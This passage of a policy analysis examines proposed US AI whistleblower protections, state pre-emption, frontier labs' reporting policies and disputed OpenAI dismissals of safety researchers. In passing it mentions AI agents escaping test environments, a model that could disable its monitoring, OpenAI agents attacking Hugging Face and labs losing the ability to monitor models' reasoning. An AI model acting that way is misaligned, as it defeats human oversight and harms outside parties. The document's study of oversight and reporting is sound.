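Under the bill, people could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. They would not have to tell the company first. The bill would also protect people who testify or help with an official investigation. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the outside recipients as federal bodies, but the bill refers only to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency". An employee could argue that this includes California's attorney general, or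 even the EU's AI Office, though a court might not accept a foreign regulator.

### From the Labor Department to court

Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not delayed the case in bad faith, the employee could take it to federal court and ask for a jury. Six months is a long time at a company that may release several models in a year, so the procedure is better at compensating people than at getting a warning heard in time.

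The bill sets a time limit for the court case, usually six years from the retaliation or three years from when the employee learned the relevant facts. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions only the six-year limit. But the earlier complaint to the Labor Department would follow the procedure in the aviation whistleblower act of 2000, which gives employees 90 days to file. An employee who knew only about the six-year limit could miss that deadline and lose the case before it reached court.

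An employee who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The bill does not specify whether lost pay includes equity. If it does, an engineer who earns about $557,000 a year, the median at Anthropic by the figures Ganz and Koch cite, would get about $1.1 million in double back pay for a year out of work. If only salary counted, and salary made up half of the engineer's pay, the amount would be about $557,000. Both amounts are far above California's $10,000 maximum penalty.

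Employers could not use a contract or company policy to take away these rights, or to force someone into private arbitration before they sought relief. This rule would have overridden the waiver and the arbitration clause in OpenAI's 2024 exit papers. But the bill sets no penalty for putting such a term in a contract, so a company could still include one.

### Where the danger standard comes from

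Congress used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which protected federal employees who exposed dangers to public health or safety. A Senate committee explained that year that the phrase should cover an engineer at the nuclear regulator who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained in general terms that the agency was doing too little for the environment. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 strengthened federal employees' rights.

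The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that has heard most of these cases, set out a test in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). Judges consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A danger that could hurt people only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify, and a harm expected soon has a better chance of qualifying than a distant one. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, had told The Washington Post that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway with too few officers on patrol. In 2010 the court held that the law protected her warning, although the danger she described was far less serious than a catastrophe.

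Judges usually give a borrowed phrase the meaning it already has, so the same test would probably apply to AI. Under it, logs of agents escaping from a test environment would count for more than a forecast for the end of the decade. The hardest cases would involve failures that have never happened before. Chambers could point out that accidents had already increased, but an engineer who thinks that a new model could disable its monitoring may have only an argument about how the system works, which a judge unfamiliar with AI might call speculative.

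### What changes for people covered by SB 53?

SB 53 uses nearly the same words, "specific and substantial danger", but requires the danger to come from one of the listed kinds of catastrophic risk. The federal bill has no such list and no minimum number of deaths. It could protect an employee who found a medical model recommending fatal doses to a handful of patients. It could also cover a criminal gang using a model to shut down hospital computers, which SB 53 leaves out if people direct the attack. The federal bill also does not exclude lawful government activity, so an employee who thought the armed forces were using an unreliable model could report the danger to a member of Congress, as long as the employee did not unlawfully reveal classified information.

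Of the three invented insiders in San Francisco, the evaluator would gain the least from the bill, because California already protects her report about biological weapons. She would gain the right to tell Congress and a clear claim to double back pay. The engineer would no longer have to prove that controlling the agents was part of his job. He would need to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial and specific and that the company was not responding properly. Showing how the agents might disable the monitoring would help his case. The self-employed contractor would gain the most, since neither California law ordinarily covers her. The bill would bar the lab from ending her work because of her report. It would not protect any of the three for taking their evidence to a journalist.

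### What the bill leaves out

Chambers spoke to a newspaper and still won, because the law for federal employees can protect disclosures to the press. The AI bill protects only reports to managers, officials and Congress. Federal law would therefore still not support the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter, even for an employee who had warned every official recipient without success.

The bill offers no financial reward for reporting. Luskin explains that Congress has typically provided rewards when it passed broad standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI. The SEC pays its awards from the penalties it collects, so the same approach could not fund awards for reporting dangers that break no law. Some AI staff could seek money under other laws, such as the False Claims Act. Legal 500 notes that someone who exposes a fraud on the government can sue on its behalf under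 that act and may receive part of the money recovered.

The bill also does not create an office with the expertise and secure systems to receive reports about AI. An employee could lawfully send a test log to a regulator where nobody could interpret it. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not require labs to run an anonymous internal channel. It does not protect an employee who refuses to take part in dangerous work but does not report it, although section 211 gives nuclear workers a right to refuse unlawful practices.

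Luskin would also protect reports that a company breached its own safety procedures, such as the rushed testing of GPT-4o. That would give employees a clearer standard than "danger", though companies could respond by weakening their procedures.

### Objections to the bill

Companies could object that the standard is too vague. The word "appropriately" in the bill adds to the vagueness, since two competent safety teams may disagree about whether a risk needs a new safeguard or a cancelled release. Supporters can reply that judges have decades of experience with the danger standard, and that a company would be liable only for punishing the person who reported a risk, not for misjudging the risk.

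A company still needs to know which employees it may discipline, so some uncertainty would remain until courts had decided a few AI cases.

Another objection is that the bill duplicates existing law. Listed companies must already comply with Sarbanes-Oxley, New York protects reports of danger, and California has SB 53. The bill does overlap with these laws, but they leave gaps, as the example of the San Francisco contractor shows. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups that back the bill argue that tech employees' most useful disclosures often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Congress has also long written whistleblower laws one industry at a time. Another ban on retaliation should add little burden for a company that already complies with New York's law.

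Leaks are a more serious risk than the bill's supporters tend to admit. The bill lets an employee send a description of a security hole to any of 535 members of Congress, whose offices were not built to guard a frontier lab's secrets. It does not protect leaks to the press, and it covers only "lawful" acts, which excludes hacking a colleague's account for evidence. But the phrase "lawful act" could also hurt honest whistleblowers. Federal trade secret immunity covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, and the bill does not extend it to dangers that break no law. If an engineer showed a regulator trade secrets to report such a danger, the lab might argue that the engineer had acted unlawfully and lost the bill's protection. A secure office, with immunity for anyone who reports to it, would deal with both problems.

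Employers may also fear that people will use the bill in ordinary employment disputes, for example to contest a dismissal for poor work. This could happen at businesses other than frontier labs, because the bill covers almost any business that uses AI. The employee would have to show a reasonable belief and a link between the report and the dismissal, and the employer could win by proving that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The aviation procedure also lets the Labor Department order someone who complains in bad faith to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, which would do little to deter a well-paid engineer. Congress could reduce the number of weak claims by limiting the bill to companies that develop advanced models, but the bill would then no longer protect a hospital employee who sees a diagnostic model fail and reports it.

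### The bill's progress in Congress

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a matching bill in the US House of Representatives, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which went to the Education and Workforce Committee.

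In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already covered them. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it as amendment 6115, one of more than 200 that senators submitted on 24 June, and says it was "ordered to lie on the table". This means the Senate had received the amendment and could take it up later, but had not voted on it.

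Grassley then tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, according to Legal 500. This procedure lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. Legal 500 does not identify an objector, and no senator's public explanation has become part of the debate.

The failure therefore shows little about how many senators oppose the whistleblower bill. Earlier that month Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, had alone blocked a different bill, which would have required an emergency kill switch in advanced AI systems. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he feared an open-ended mandate and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A senator could make a similar complaint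 about the whistleblower bill's broad definition of AI, though that bill would not require anyone to redesign a product.

By early December 2026 the whistleblower bill had not become law. Congress was still negotiating the final defence bill, and the additions that drew most attention concerned exports of AI chips to China. If the whistleblower protections do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Because the whistleblower bill has sponsors from both parties, it may survive that change better than most.

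### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger proposal, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The 269-page draft covers subjects ranging from safety audits to teacher training. Section 113 would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues count the draft among the proposals that broadly follow good practice and protect both internal and external reports, but they consider Grassley's bill the strongest.

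The draft would also have overridden, or pre-empted, some state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that it would have blocked state rules on how companies build AI models, and that this ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with national rules.

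The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills and put most of its safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The summary in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, but no protection against retaliation. According to PolicyRisk (2026), within 180 days of becoming law, the act would give people a confidential way to report critical safety incidents. This channel would be useful, but it would not protect employees from retaliation if their managers found out they had used it.

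### Would pre-emption remove California's protections?

General state employment laws would probably remain in force. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the June draft preserved state laws of general applicability, and California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 both apply to every industry.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter is at greater risk because it applies only to frontier developers and is part of one of the laws that Congress would federalize. A lab could argue that all of SB 53 regulates model development. An employee could reply that the chapter regulates how companies treat their staff. The outcome would depend on the final wording, and Congress could settle it with one sentence that expressly preserves state whistleblower laws. Anthropic says its leaked draft bill left those laws to the states, so at least one large lab has accepted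 the idea.

Even if the chapter survived, pre-emption could weaken it indirectly. If Congress cancelled SB 53's transparency duties, employees would have fewer violations of state law to report under section 1102.5. That section also covers violations of federal law, so new federal duties could fill the gap if they took effect at the same time. If the state duties ended a year before the federal ones began, an ordinary engineer could have much less to report under that section during that year.

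The worst result for insiders would be a law that removed SB 53's chapter without replacing it. Covered employees would lose the anonymous channel and their right to report catastrophic dangers that break no law. Passing Grassley's bill alongside the FRONTIER Act would restore that right in a broader form, but not the anonymous channel. Grassley's bill contains no pre-emption clause, so passing it alone should leave California's protections in place.

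Congress has not settled on any of these versions. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations had stalled. In the House, Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Under her version, a court might have to decide whether SB 53's whistleblower chapter is stricter than a federal law that protects more people but gives them no anonymous channel.

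## What do the laboratories' own reporting policies promise?

A lab can promise its staff more than the law requires. OpenAI invites employees and contractors to report dangers that break no law, and says it will not punish them for doing so. This promise would cover the engineer and the self-employed contractor whom California's statutes probably leave out. But AIWI, in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), warns that such promises usually do not create rights an employee can enforce, because American technology companies generally keep their power to dismiss staff at will.

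### OpenAI's two versions

OpenAI published its first Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. OpenAI (2024) told staff to report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. It treated objections to launches and strategy as concerns about business decisions and referred them to the responsible teams. An engineer's complaint that a launch was reckless might therefore have gone to the people planning that launch.

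The current version, which OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January, has a separate category for AI safety concerns. These include any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, such as a gap in testing or a breach of its safety framework. The policy is much broader than SB 53 because it sets no minimum number of deaths and is not limited to risk staff. Employees can also go to a public authority without telling the company first.

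OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. When someone reports misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. An investigator tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. When someone raises a safety concern, the Compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may conclude that they are, or pass the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadline for the review, so the answer to a concern about a launch may come after the launch.

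A light procedure suits disagreements about risk, where there may be no one at fault, but works less well for rushed testing, because an investigator could establish what the testers skipped.

The policy also lists leaks to the media as misconduct. An appendix for EU staff explains when the whistleblower directive may protect public disclosure, but employees elsewhere get no such exception. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) said it distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and cited national security as a reason to forbid the latter.

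### Anthropic's partial policy

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI, in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), credited the company with being the first frontier lab to do so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary safety framework. Other misconduct falls under policies the company had not published.

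In July 2026 Anthropic still described its anonymous reporting channel as one for violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This narrow scope matters more now that the company has replaced some of its hard commitments with nonbinding goals, since an employee can't easily report a breach of a goal. Anthropic also has a separate framework for complying with SB 53, and outsiders cannot tell from this description whether staff would use the same channel to report breaches of it.

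### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American labs have published less. Google has a public code of conduct with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation, but no public whistleblowing policy for Google DeepMind. Meta's code refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that outsiders cannot read, and the company says it is writing a procedure for AI risks. Both companies gave more detail in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. xAI did not answer that survey, but an earlier one recorded xAI's reason for keeping its policy private: "Only applies to xAI employees" (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

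The table combines the published policies with the survey answers and the institute's findings, as they stood in mid-2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public document | Full policy | Policy on safety-framework breaches only | Code of conduct | Code of conduct, harassment policy |
| Who may report | Staff, contractors, others providing services | Staff, board members, apparently research partners | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners, suppliers | Same groups as Google |
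| What counts | Misconduct and any good-faith safety concern | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of law or the code, and AI safety failures | Breaches of the code; AI procedure in preparation |
| Who receives it | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, hotline | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the officer is accused | Board, ethics officer, Compliance, Legal, HR, outside party | For AI risks, a governance team, the chief AI officer and a risk director |
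| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal against the outcome | None stated | None stated | Some provision, details not public | None stated |
| Reports outside the company | Authorities; press only where EU law allows | Authorities | Authorities and, the company says, journalists in some cases | Authorities |
| Regular public figures on use | No | No | No | No |

### When the recipient also defends the company

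Under OpenAI's 2024 policy, the legal team received reports and would also have defended the company if a whistleblower sued. Transformer called this a major conflict of interest. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, points out that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and need not pass a complaint on to the government.

Reporting a concern to a company lawyer can hurt a whistleblower's case in court. If an evaluator tells the lawyer about a missing test result and her manager fires her two months later, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The lawyer's notes might help her, but the company could try to withhold them under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's new policy that rules this out.

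OpenAI has since put its Compliance team in charge of the reporting process. AIWI welcomed the change but could not tell how independent Compliance is from the company's lawyers and executives. Taking reports away from lawyers does not remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic sends reports of possible safety policy violations to the officer responsible for that policy, and Meta plans to send reports about AI risks to its chief AI officer, among others.

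An outside recipient of reports, such as an ombudsperson, would have less reason to protect an executive. But that person would need to understand test logs and have access to confidential systems, and would probably still depend on the company for payment. Outsourcing only the reporting software provides much less independence. Anthropic takes anonymous reports through a system run by the compliance firm NAVEX, but its own officer reads them.

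Direct access to the board would let employees bypass the executives. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but the company's published policy does not list the board among the places to take a concern. Compliance decides whether a safety concern reaches the board's safety committee, and an employee who disagrees with that decision has no stated right of appeal.

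Companies could also hire an outside auditor to check a sample of past reports, how long the replies took, and what happened to the people who filed the reports. Homewood and colleagues suggest that an accounting firm and AI specialists work together to review each year whether a lab follows its safety framework. The same team could examine the reporting channel. The review would cost money and take staff time, and a careless one could give employees false confidence in an unsafe channel.

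### Why companies want to hear first

OpenAI argues that judging a safety concern takes a lot of context, so staff should usually start with normal discussion. The argument is good because a colleague may settle a question in minutes that a regulator would need weeks to understand.

There is some evidence that companies benefit too. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the web page for its publication campaign, cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This does not prove that the reports prevented the fines and lawsuits, since a well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer rules.

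Reporting internally can be risky for the employee. According to AIWI, about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported inside their companies, but so had 95% of the people in retaliation cases the agency documented. These percentages describe different groups, so they do not show how likely an internal report is to lead to retaliation. Still, an employee who gives her name to a manager risks retaliation that an anonymous report to a regulator might avoid.

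### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI began its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories. AIWI (2025) asked labs to publish first their policies (Level 1 transparency) and then evidence of how well those policies work (Level 2). Level 2 would include the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation, and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company. The other figures matter because a small number of reports could mean either that little is wrong or that nobody trusts the channel.

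By January 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had published policies, and neither had reached Level 2. Anthropic has promised internal and outside reviews of its system but has not promised to publish the results. Publishing yearly statistics is fairly common elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft among the large companies that do so, and AIWI cites a study of 70 Dutch companies that found 54% did. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, had answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

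AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2026 policy and judged that the company had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It also noted that the policy does not mention the monthly updates to whistleblowers that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them anyway.

The Future of Life Institute uses a more detailed test, scoring each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria drawn from international standards, the EU directive and concerns specific to AI. The criteria cover reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the reporting system, and AI safety. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The four leading companies all scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work.

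Small differences between these averages mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although the company's policy says the Integrity Line provides it. It also gave OpenAI zero for protecting people who report AI risks to outside bodies, although the policy protects reports to any authority and mentions California's hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". Full marks on both criteria would raise OpenAI's overall score, which is the average of the five group averages, to about 6.1 and put the company first. AIWI supported the institute's research on these policies, so the two organisations' ratings are not fully independent.

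Employees also need to know what would count as a breach of the company's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes it hard for an employee to show that managers broke the rules.

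### Scores and practice

A company can score well even when its employees' experience is very different, as happened at Google. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether any of their agreements contained clauses that could deter staff from disclosing AI risks. Google answered that it included none, and scored 9 out of 10 on that point. A few months later, its British staff found the lifelong ban on criticism in their contracts. Google may have reasoned that the clause could not lawfully block a protected disclosure, or whoever answered may not have known about it. The institute says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

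Meta scored reasonably well on its written protections too. Yet it obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her critical memoir, *Careless People*, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her dispute is not about AI safety, but Meta's AI researchers may still draw conclusions from it. The institute tries to capture such cases in a separate assessment of each company's record. That record is also hard to interpret, since a company may have no public disputes only because its employees are afraid to speak out.

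Staff may not know what their policy says. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier labs and found that many did not know about or understand the reporting system. One said that managers automatically learned who had taken the whistleblowing training. Another expected that using the official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually distrustful. A company could use an anonymous survey to check whether other staff share these views. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

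### Help from outside the company

AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern, even internally. The lawyer can check which laws apply, read the equity agreement for terms that let the company take shares back, and explain how to keep a record lawfully. Employees can easily get record-keeping wrong at OpenAI, which treats taking documents outside its systems as misconduct unless the law protects it.

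AIWI's Contact Hub connects insiders with pro bono lawyers and specialised nonprofits, and helps whistleblowers find money for their defence. Psst.org, another nonprofit, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry. This help can pay for a case, but it is unlikely to replace the equity a researcher might lose.

AIWI runs Third Opinion, a secure service for insiders who are not yet sure they have anything to report. They can question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. For example, an evaluator whose team has just discarded a test could ask whether good laboratories ever discard tests of that kind. If the experts know an innocent explanation, she can drop the matter without having accused anyone.

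## What happened when AI safety staff were dismissed?

Since 2024 OpenAI has dismissed at least five people who had challenged it over safety, security or a product launch. The company, or someone familiar with its decision, attributed each dismissal instead to a leak, discrimination against a colleague, or mishandled information. No court has ruled on any of these disputes, and the two sides agree on only some of the facts.

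### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. In April 2024 Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner was also an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman the previous November, so office politics could also explain his firing.

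Aschenbrenner says he sent the board a memo criticising OpenAI's security after a major security incident. By his account, which thezvi reproduces, human resources gave him an official warning for this and called his concern about Chinese espionage racist. As for the leak, he says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

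Aschenbrenner accepts that he shared a document outside OpenAI, but disputes that it was sensitive. His most serious claim is that the company told him it was firing him, instead of giving him another warning, "because of the security memo". Nobody has published a record of that conversation.

### An executive who opposed a launch

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

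The employee was dismissed after she objected to the product, but that does not show that her objection caused the dismissal. Outsiders cannot judge the company's explanation because the evidence behind the discrimination allegation is not public. Even if her objection played a part, she might have no whistleblower claim, because opposing a lawful product is a disagreement about strategy. She would have a stronger claim if she had warned that the launch would break a law, such as one protecting children.

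### Warnings that executives set aside

Companies can also ignore employees' warnings without dismissing anyone. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from September 2026, describes emails in which two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

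Journalists read these messages, so the warnings are better documented than most claims about events inside OpenAI. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. The investigation does not describe any retaliation against the two employees.

### The researchers who worked with METR

Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak study whether people can supervise AI by reading its chain of thought, the working notes a reasoning model writes while solving a problem. In a 2025 paper they led before joining OpenAI, they urged developers to keep these notes readable. Jasmine Wang, who later managed programmes for OpenAI's safety team, was a co-author.

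After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, investigate. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Balesni worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation, and Korbak was the evaluators' main technical contact.

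Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what followed. Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while a vice president, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from the evaluators. Balesni was meanwhile arguing against new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. By August he had drafted a proposal that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people could not read. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

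On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October.

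Both sides agree on most of this sequence, including the use of Signal, which OpenAI had not approved. They disagree about whether any of the three revealed confidential information and why the company fired them. Greenblatt denies giving any confidential information to The Information.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three had violated policies more than once. It has not published the details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

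The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company and were given no written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni also said the stated reason was a pretext. He later wrote that part of him wished the cause were only a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

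Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. She says she asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

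OpenAI's fear of leaks had a basis. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that on 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. That kind of threat gives a company good reason to enforce its secrecy rules, but the arrest is not evidence of what these three did.

### The letter and OpenAI's response

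On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep supporting open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also asked for written rules on how employees may work with external safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

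That agreement is weak evidence about the dismissals because, as thezvi notes, the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. Its later treatment of outside evaluators is more informative. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.

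Critics say this falls well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Even so, an employee may have to let the company know before telling an assessor about a hidden problem.

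Twenty House Democrats also asked Altman about the firings in a letter dated 29 October, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The company had until 13 November to answer, but no reply appears to have become public by early December.

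### How a court decides a retaliation claim

In California, someone who sues over retaliation must usually prove that:

- they made a report that the law protects;
- the employer knew about the report, or believed they had made one;
- the employer harmed them, for example by firing them;
- the report was a contributing factor in that decision.

A contributing factor is anything that helped bring about the decision, whether or not it was the main reason. The employee has to show only that each of these points is more likely true than not.

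The burden then moves to the employer, which must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway, for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. This standard requires the employer to show that its claim is highly probable, not just more likely than not. Courts do not turn the standard into a percentage, but a jury that saw only a 60% chance that the company would have fired the person anyway should find for the employee. SB 53 and section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, both use this two-step test.

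The California Supreme Court explained the test in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who worked for a paint manufacturer, said his supervisor had told him to mistint slow-selling paint so that the company would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this, and the company later fired him, citing poor performance. The court held that he did not have to prove this explanation was a pretext. An employee who performed badly can still win if the report contributed to the dismissal and the employer cannot show that it would have fired them for poor performance alone. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that whistleblowers suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act do not have to prove that their employer intended to retaliate.

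If OpenAI told Aschenbrenner, as he says, that he was fired rather than warned because of the memo, the company would have struggled at the second step to prove that it would have fired him anyway. But the memo would also have had to count as a protected report. SB 53 did not exist in 2024, and section 1102.5 would have covered the memo only if he reasonably suspected a breach of law.

### Do conversations with an outside evaluator count?

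This test shows which of Balesni, Korbak and Wang's conversations the law might protect, but it is not enough to determine who is right, because most of the relevant evidence is private.

Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt probably would not qualify as protected reports. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists outside evaluators among the people who may receive one, even if the company invited them in. METR's researchers were not OpenAI employees with authority to correct the problem, though a lawyer could argue that METR was conducting the company's own investigation.

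If OpenAI fired Korbak only for how he communicated with METR, which is the reason he says it gave him, he may have no claim under either law, even if he followed every instruction. He would have a better legal case if OpenAI fired him for his internal warnings, as he believes, but he would need evidence of that.

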